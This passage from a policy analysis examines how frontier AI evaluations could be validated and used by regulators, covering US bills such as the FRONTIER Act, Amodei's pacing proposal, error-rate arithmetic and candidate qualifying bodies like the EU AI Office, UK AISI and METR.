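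China comes closest to requiring approval for models. Since August 2023, companies there have had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice the filing works much like a licence. Under TC260-003, the technical standard published for it in 2024, at least 90 per cent of sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and at most 5 per cent of those it should answer. These tests mostly check for forbidden content, such as political material and discrimination, so a model could pass them and still be very good at hacking.

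The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market but does not approve models in advance. Conner describes current US practice as "de facto" licensing, although Executive Order 14409 rules out a licensing requirement.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: a duty to be tested

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Those that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

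The bill sets no safety criteria for a model to meet, so a developer that takes part could release a model that did badly. Its release ban also doesn't stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) overstated the ban by describing it as blocking release until a model meets the bill's safety criteria.

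The department would use classified tests, which the bill does not name, to measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", such as loss of control or use as a weapon by a foreign adversary. Congress would be the main user of the results. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to use the test data to recommend a permanent oversight system, including certification and licensing requirements. Officials would therefore learn how well the tests work before any release depended on a score.

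### The FRONTIER Act: licensed verifiers and emergency orders

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft covered frontier models as well as subjects such as the workforce and cybersecurity. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Seven weeks after releasing the draft, the two introduced its core provisions, on frontier models, as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

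Under the July text, the Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier would judge whether, with the developer's precautions in place, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

To get a licence, a verifier would have to submit a plan containing its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the department would have to find every element adequate. The department would also have to revoke the licence if new technology made the methods obsolete. This is close to qualification, but the approval would cover only that verifier's plan. A second verifier using the same benchmark would have to defend it again, and the bill does not appear to require the department to publish the plans or the evidence behind them.

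The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk":

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary can issue one on a preliminary determination, without any technical assessment. It lasts up to 45 days.
2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to apply. The Secretary must then show that adequate evidence supports the order, and must decide within 30 days.
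3. **Final order.** This requires a written finding. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding.
4. **Court review.** A federal court in Washington can set aside a final order that is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

An evaluation could become part of the legal case at the third step. If the Secretary has published methods relevant to the finding, officials must apply them to the developer's case and include the assessment. But the bill does not specify any methods or require the Secretary to publish them, so the Secretary could avoid this requirement by publishing none.

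A qualified evaluation may be better suited to deciding when to lift an order. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once they are met. For example, an order could require that skilled attackers fail, in a fixed number of attempts, to get weapons advice past the model's new safeguards. The developer would know this requirement in advance and could not complain that officials kept raising the standard. But officials would have to keep the individual tasks secret, as with the NSA's benchmark.

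### Stricter bills and outright bans

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it by early December 2026. They were a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring developers to get approval before every release of an advanced model.

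Other politicians want to ban whole kinds of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level AI department, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna planned a ban on self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

A ban still needs a way to identify the models it covers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the Sanders bill would prohibit. If so, enforcing the definition literally would produce false alarms from the first day, and better testing would not fix that.

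### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in June that the government test models much as it tests aircraft. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's summary of the plan, the government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed. OpenAI's rival proposal gave its evaluator no power to block a release.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic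 has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

The outline does not appear to name a test or a score for either power, and the two would need very different evidence. For the waiting period, testers only have to show that one model is much stronger than another, which a set of benchmarks might do reasonably well. To block a training run, officials would have to judge a model that does not exist yet. They could test its predecessor or an early version, but they would still have to forecast what the finished model could do.

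| Question | Hawley–Blumenthal testing | FRONTIER Act emergency order | Amodei's waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Nobody has to approve; the Energy Department tests | The Commerce Secretary | Not settled |
| What quantity is measured? | Likelihood of adverse incidents | Whether catastrophe is present or impending | How much stronger a model is than earlier ones |
| What result changes the decision? | None | No score set | A large gain, not yet defined |
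| What follows for the developer? | A report on the model's risks | Suspension or restriction | 60 to 90 days before the model can help build the next |
| What does each kind of error cost? | Either misleads Congress about what rules it needs | A miss may cost lives; a false alarm may keep a useful model from everyone | A miss lets research speed up unchecked; a false alarm costs two or three months |
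| Does the evaluation settle the matter? | No, it informs later law | No, the Secretary makes the finding | It could, as a trigger |

### *An FDA for AI?*

The main scholarly analysis of approval for frontier models is *An FDA for AI?* (2024) by Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell. By approval regulation they mean a government licence that depends, at least partly, on a required minimum of experiments. They argue that a simple copy of the drug system would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons:

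- It is hard to define the product.
- The uncertainty about harms is so deep that nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of them.
- The risks may spread.
- Many different actors share the work of building and deploying a model.

Carpenter and Ezell thought that better evaluations, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could overcome some of these problems.

The FRONTIER Act offers partial answers to two of them. An emergency order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, unless the order says otherwise, which makes the product harder to redefine. The order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helps them do what it forbids. The bill does much less about uncertainty. Verifiers would have to weigh the "probability and magnitude" of benefits and catastrophic risks,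 which Carpenter and Ezell doubted anyone could estimate. An evaluation of dangerous abilities also doesn't measure a model's benefits, so it covers only half of that comparison.

### How accurate an evaluation would have to be

Suppose that 2 per cent of the models a regulator examines are dangerous, and that 90 per cent of those fail its evaluation. How strong the case is for banning a model that fails then depends on how often harmless models also fail. The last column shows how many harmless models would have to pass, with no failures, to support each harmless-model failure rate at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

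| Harmless models that fail | Chance that a failing model is dangerous | Harmless models needed for validation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 29 |
| 1.8% | 51% | 165 |
| 0.2% | 90% | About 1,500 |

Under the rule used earlier for the NSA's designations, a 16 per cent chance that a model is dangerous justifies a ban if a miss is more than about five and a half times as bad as a false alarm. A miss probably is that much worse when many lives are at stake. Yet about five in six of the banned models would be harmless, and their developers could cite the same figures in court. A regulator that wanted to be 90 per cent sure before banning a model would need to validate its test on far more frontier models than exist.

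Under a licensing system, the developer has to show that its model is safe enough. Tests that rule danger out are better suited to this, but they can also flag many harmless models. In the earlier example of such a test, 540 of 900 harmless models scored high. That is tolerable if a high score leads to extra safeguards or a closer look, but if it meant no licence, most harmless models would never reach the public.

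A temporary order needs less certainty than a permanent refusal, because a mistaken 45-day suspension does far less damage. Mistakenly approving a dangerous model is harder to undo. A regulator can withdraw a drug, and a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. An authority that qualified an evaluation for release decisions would therefore need much stricter evidence for open-weight models.

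An order would also have to survive review in court. Judges who review an order for arbitrariness mostly ask whether the agency considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, and they don't redo the science. A test qualified before the dispute would help the Secretary defend the order, as it would help the European Commission defend a fine. It would also help a developer whose model had passed, because the Secretary would have to explain why a risk was imminent despite the result.

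### The objections

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). He had made a similar argument in September (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). He also holds that developers are responsible for making their technology safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The plan generally met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

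This objection has some merit, since a large company can absorb months of testing more easily than a small one. But it applies more to some proposals than to others. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets the same minimum fine for every developer above the compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act requires only the largest companies to use a licensed verifier, and verifiers must prove their independence from the industry.

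Other critics share the suspicion but still want regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow, and objects to letting the industry police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, argues against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. On this view, a public authority should judge the tests even if companies develop them, as drug regulators do with tools like AIM-NASH.

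The second objection, that the tests are too immature to justify a ban, is harder to answer. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's proposal left its test methods and assessors largely unspecified, and policymakers would have to build much of what is missing. A regime that can block releases also needs test methods and assessors, and depends on them more. Supporters can reply that officials could start with decisions where errors are tolerable, such as ordering further tests, and add the power to refuse a licence later. But that takes time, and it assumes that no model becomes catastrophically dangerous while officials are still learning.

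### What the next Congress may take up

The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have left committee, although *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of its sponsors pushed for a vote on amendments in September. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump could still veto a bill.

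The three frontier bills are the likely starting point. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised FRONTIER Act now covers catastrophic risk from self-improving AI and sets a federal minimum for state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) shows that the July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers, and that its sponsors had the California, New York and Illinois laws in mind. None of the three bills would now override stronger state laws. More members of Congress are also calling for a ban on AI that improves itself without human direction.

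California may act sooner. In November, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended state powers to cap AI self-improvement and to order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with legislators on this from January. On 7 December a state senator introduced bills for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and for emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). To enforce a moratorium, the state would need to tell when AI has moved from helping researchers to improving itself. METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic suggests this would be hard to measure.

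## Who could qualify an evaluation

The FDA qualifies measuring tools and also decides whether companies may sell the drugs tested with them. When it qualifies a tool, it commits to relying on it later. The EMA is in almost the same position. Its committee qualifies tools and recommends whether to approve drugs, and the European Commission, which formally grants approval, nearly always follows the recommendation.

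For frontier models these roles are mostly separate. UK AISI has run some of the most demanding published tests of hacking skill, but developers decide whether to release the models. California's attorney general can sue a developer over a false safety claim, but the state's law gives no office the power to test the model. If an expert body qualified an evaluation today, most officials who might use the result would be free to ignore it.

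### Five tests for a qualifying authority

A body that qualified AI evaluations would need five things:

1. **Power to bind.** The deciding body has to accept the finding, either by law or because it has committed itself in advance.
2. **Technical capacity.** The authority's staff can find the faults in an evaluation and rerun it themselves.
3. **Independence.** Neither developers nor politicians can change a finding or punish the authority for it.
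4. **Access.** The authority can run the evaluation on unreleased models and see confidential results. It needs this from several developers, because models from one company are too alike to count as separate cases.
5. **Power to withdraw.** It can cancel a qualification, and deciding bodies then stop relying on the evaluation.

It is hard to have all five. Developers mostly give access voluntarily, so a private body that offends them may lose it. A government body can have a legal right to access, but it usually answers to politicians who also want the AI industry to grow.

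| Candidate | Power to bind | Capacity | Independence | Access | Power to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, over its own decisions | Small | Good from developers, weaker from politics | Legal right, for limited purposes | Yes |
| US centre at Commerce | None | Small, with recent departures | Weak from politics | Voluntary | Only its own advice |
| NSA | Yes, over one designation | Strong on hacking | Good from developers, weak from politics | Voluntary | Yes, but in secret |
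| UK AISI | None | Strong | Part of a ministry, relies on developers' goodwill | Voluntary | Only its own advice |
| State offices | Possible in New York, through rules | Very small | Good from developers | No right to models | Yes, for their own rules |
| Illinois auditors | Only over their own reports | Varies | The developer hires them | Materials needed for the audit | None |
| Standards bodies | Only if a law refers to the standard | Broad but part-time | Company staff take part | None | Slow |
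| Private evaluators | None | Strong | Rely on developers for access | The best, at some companies | Only their own findings |
| International board | Only if its members agree | Does not exist yet | Depends on its members | None | Only if its members agree |

### The EU AI Office and its scientists

The AI Office is in the best legal position to qualify an evaluation, because it is part of the Commission, which takes the main decisions under the AI Act. The Commission could accept an evaluation in guidance or name one in a delegated act on classification, and could withdraw it in the same way. The EU's courts might still find the evaluation unsuitable.

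Its main weakness is its small staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In September the New York Times counted about 40 people in the office's safety unit and found that the unit was still building technical expertise (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Suppose the office qualified one evaluation for each of the four risks in the code of practice and replaced each one every six months. If each replacement took three experts the full six months, the work would occupy 12 people, a third of a 36-person unit that also has to supervise every provider.

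The Joint Research Centre could do much of this work. It already runs a laboratory that validates alternatives to animal testing, so it has experience checking whether a new test predicts what an older, more expensive one would show. The AI Act's scientific panel could then review the evidence. Neither can bind the AI Office, which would have to adopt their findings itself.

The Commission can demand access to a model to check a provider's compliance or investigate a systemic risk, but trying out a new evaluation serves neither purpose. It might therefore have to ask providers for help, or collect evidence slowly from models it was already examining. According to Uuk's summary, the Act also generally exempts testing before a model's release, which made it unclear whether the office could act on the Hugging Face incident.

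The AI Office is also part of the Commission, whose political leaders have other aims. According to Uuk's summary, fears about competitiveness have slowed the Act's implementation. The same fears could lead the Commission to delay withdrawing a lenient test if the replacement would put more European companies under the stricter rules. Publishing the Joint Research Centre's evidence would at least let outsiders see whether officials had ignored it.

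### The American agencies and the White House

The Commerce Department's AI centre would be the obvious technical authority in the United States. It belongs to NIST, which has long experience with measurement standards, and several developers have agreed to give it models. But its $10 million budget is about one-eighth of UK AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now its acting director.

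In October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to its science and technology director and the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited those two directors to co-manage the centre. In November the Associated Press (via ABC News) reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit technology companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

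There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result. Still, an authority must be able to announce that an evaluation missed a dangerous model, even when the government has just cleared that model for release. Staff who report informally to the White House have no clear protection if they make such an announcement. A fixed term for the director, a separate budget and a duty to publish withdrawals would give them some protection.

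The NSA already meets more of the five tests than the Commerce centre. It has expert hackers, and the executive order gives its director authority over designating covered models. But its competence is in cyberattacks, so it is poorly suited to judge evaluations of biological risk or manipulation. Its benchmark is also classified, so other deciding bodies could not use it even if the outside assessors proposed by the Federation of American Scientists had checked it.

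### The UK institute

UK AISI is probably the public body best equipped technically to qualify evaluations. It has about eight times the US centre's funding and has published tests on hacking, sabotage and safeguards. However, no British law requires anyone to act on its findings. It also designs many of the evaluations it runs, so it would have to stop judging its own work. One team could review another's test, but an outside panel would be more convincing.

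Developers give the institute access voluntarily, so it could not safely withdraw an evaluation that a company had relied on unless British law gave it a right to test.

### State offices, auditors and standards committees

New York's AI office could give a qualified evaluation some binding force by referring to it in rules, but it has too few staff to validate one. The state's new testing centre could do the technical work, although it has no right of access to unreleased models. California and Illinois would depend on someone else's findings.

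An Illinois auditor can decide which test to trust in one audit, but another auditor can decide differently the next year. The developer also hires the auditor. Auditors would therefore be well suited to using a qualified evaluation, but not to deciding whether to qualify it.

Standards committees have members from many organisations and can agree on exact procedures, such as how many attempts a model gets. In the EU, a harmonised standard could create a presumption of compliance. But committee members often work for the companies the standard will affect, and the committees have no models to test. They could write the protocol once somebody else had shown that the evaluation works.

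### Private evaluators inside the companies

Some private evaluators now see more of the leading models than most officials do. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

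OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

METR also has experience with several companies. In a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. An authority would need access to a similar range of companies to validate an evaluation.

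The redaction terms can matter very little or a great deal. In the pilot, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. In METR's October assessment of Anthropic, however, the company redacted most of the key evidence. A reader who can't see the evidence has to trust METR, and a court or a rival developer may be unwilling to.

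METR has shown one way to limit this problem. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's reviewers saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark each conclusion that depended on nonpublic evidence. METR published both the original and the updated review, with an appendix on the differences. An authority could issue and revise its qualification opinions in much the same way.

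Even so, an embedded assessor is not a qualifying authority. Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners, but Anthropic could end METR's access by declining to renew their agreement, which a bank cannot do to its examiners. OpenAI also describes its independent lab work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. If such an evaluator also qualified tests, it would be judging its own methods or those of its competitors.

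### The accord and the industry's planned authority

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a White House accord that calls for four layers of control over frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them:

- internal controls on capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
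- an independent committee of the board of directors

The external auditor will need ways to judge whether the controls work, so the accord could create demand for qualified evaluations. But the accord creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding, and according to ABC News, his administration has not said how it will monitor the companies.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan an industry body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing models before release and certify outside auditors. The companies are discussing whether it should test models itself, according to a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026, *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*).

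The model for this body is FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA, and the AI companies first wanted federal oversight too. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind in July. Stan writes that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

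Without oversight, the planned authority would have good technical capacity and probably good access, but little independence. Its members could agree to follow its findings, but nobody has set out what would happen if a member refused to follow them. A company that refused to join would be outside the system.

Private rules may have more force if a stock exchange sets them. The Long-Term Stock Exchange has filed proposed standards with the SEC that would require an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards (Traders Magazine, *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC*, 2026). An exchange can usually remove a company that breaks its listing rules, but a developer could list its shares elsewhere.

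### If the deciding body qualifies the evaluation

An advantage of the FDA's arrangement is that the authority knows the consequences of its errors. The AI Office, for example, can tell whether a high score will lead to an inquiry or a fine, and can set the required accuracy accordingly. It also sees how the evaluation performs in real cases, and can stop using it immediately if it misses dangerous models.

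If one body chooses the test, runs it and penalises companies on the result, its officials would have reasons to defend a bad test, since withdrawing it might cast doubt on their earlier decisions. In the EU, the Joint Research Centre could collect the evidence and the scientific panel could publish its opinion before the AI Office decides. Officials would find that record harder to ignore, although the AI Office would still make the final decision.

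This arrangement also repeats work. If the AI Office, New York and a future federal regulator each needed a test of biological risk, each would have to find scarce experts and obtain the same models.

Taxpayers could pay for the work, or developers could pay through a compulsory levy. Twelve experts at an assumed $300,000 each would cost $3.6 million a year, more than a third of the US centre's present budget. If five developers split that cost and each had $500 million in revenue, the state laws' cut-off for a large developer, each would pay about 0.14 per cent of its revenue. Laboratory trials and computing power would add a lot to this. Fees from drug companies already cover well over half of the FDA's spending on human drugs. The fees give the agency a steady income, but companies help negotiate the terms every five years, which gives them some influence.

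### If a technical body keeps a list that regulators adopt

The United States has used an arrangement like this for encryption since 1995. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program, run by NIST and Canada's cyber security centre, checks the hardware or software that performs a product's encryption. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer pays an accredited private laboratory to test the module against a federal standard.
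2. The laboratory sends its report to the programme.
3. Government staff review the report. If they are satisfied, they issue a certificate and add the module to a public list.
4. US federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive unclassified information must choose validated modules.
5. The programme can revoke a certificate. Otherwise the certificate normally stays active for five years.

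The agencies do not need their own cryptographers to check every product. Private laboratories do most of the testing but do not make the final decision. For AI, one well-staffed body could similarly serve the AI Office, state regulators and Illinois auditors, which looks like the best use of a small number of experts.

The comparison is limited because the programme checks products against a written specification, while an AI authority would have to establish that an evaluation predicts real-world outcomes. Validation has also often taken more than a year, by which time an AI evaluation could be saturated. Five years would be far too long for an AI evaluation's certificate to last.

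A central list also spreads the central body's mistakes. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included a random-number generator promoted by the NSA. Cryptographers warned the next year that its design could hide a back door. NIST did not advise against using it until 2013, after leaked documents increased the suspicion, and later removed it from the standard. By then the generator was in widely sold security products, and some modules containing it had passed validation. An AI authority that depended on an intelligence agency for expertise would run a similar risk.

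A technical body also doesn't know what each regulator will do with a result. In the invented example at the start, a regulator for which a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm should follow the evaluation, while one for which it is 100 times as bad should instead give every model extra scrutiny. The technical body could therefore measure the two error rates and state the conditions in which they hold, and each regulator could decide whether they are good enough for its own decision. Each regulator would in effect issue its own qualification without repeating the expensive measurements.

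Regulators would also have to adopt the list as it changes. If a rule copied the list as it stood on one date, officials could keep using an evaluation after the technical body had withdrawn it. A safer rule would automatically suspend the use of any withdrawn evaluation but require the regulator to approve a new one before it took effect.

Public money or a levy could pay for the central body, and developers or test designers could pay laboratories for the routine work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose authors include former senior AI officials of the NSA and NIST, proposes separating safety specifications, testing infrastructure and evaluation. Under its proposal, no money from AI companies should influence the specifications, but the companies could fund shared testing equipment through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which develops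 AI benchmarks. Read strictly, the proposal would rule out using a levy to pay the people who decide what counts as a valid test. However, a levy is less dangerous than a voluntary fee because a developer cannot withhold it after an unwelcome finding.

### If accredited private bodies qualify the evaluation

Private bodies can pay the salaries technical experts command, and some already have the access public bodies lack. They could probably start sooner than a new agency and update their findings faster. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would play a similar role, each bringing its own methods for the Commerce Department to approve.

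Competition between accredited bodies is a problem when developers can choose which one judges their evaluation. Suppose that five bodies each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly accepting a poor evaluation. If a developer can apply to all five in turn, and the bodies' errors are independent, the chance that at least one accepts it is 41 per cent. A body known for approving evaluations would also get more business.

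The Council on Foreign Relations compares companies that fund their own evaluators with bond issuers, which pay the agencies that rate their bonds. That system lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. American regulators had written these private ratings into their rules, and in 2010 Congress ordered federal agencies to remove them. Regulators that relied on private qualifications for AI tests could end up having to remove those too.

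A public body could reduce the risk by assigning each application to a reviewer at random, paying reviewers from a common fund, publishing every rejection and barring reviewers from qualifying their own tests. But it would then need enough expertise to supervise the reviewers and the power to overrule them. With these additions, the arrangement would closely resemble the encryption programme.

### Accepting another country's finding

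A drug regulator's acceptance can have limited effect across borders. PathAI had to convince both the FDA and the EMA, and the two agencies' contexts of use for AIM-NASH do not match exactly. The encryption programme has been more successful because two governments have run it together from the start.

Chemical safety testing offers a middle course. Under a 1981 decision of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), member countries accept one another's safety data if the laboratory followed agreed test guidelines and good laboratory practice, but each country draws its own conclusions from the data. The AI Office could similarly accept error rates measured in Britain and decide for itself what score should trigger an inquiry. Britain would have to share enough detail for the office to check the work, and results that depended on classified American tasks would be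 hard to use.

Trust in the institution matters too. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported independent testing and a US-led body, but disagreed about Washington's role. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body.

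Canada has proposed an international alternative, a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. Prime Minister Mark Carney raised the idea with other leaders in September, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). Karadeglija (2026) reports in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* that Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters on 3 December that something needed to be set up very quickly. Neither account describes powers to test models or to bind national regulators.

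The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. That board coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and promotes common policies, according to FSB (2026). Its decisions do not legally bind its members, so a similar board for AI could not make the European Commission or an American agency accept an evaluation.

The board could still help with validation. Members could run the same evaluation on models from their own countries, without seeing one another's scores, and pool the results into a larger and more varied sample than any one authority could obtain. The sample might lack the most important models, though, because the leading closed models are American. In September, Canada and about 20 other countries called for stronger oversight of AI while the United States rejected any push to regulate it, according to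 The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Without American cooperation, the board would have to test released versions with their safeguards on, or persuade the developers to take part directly.
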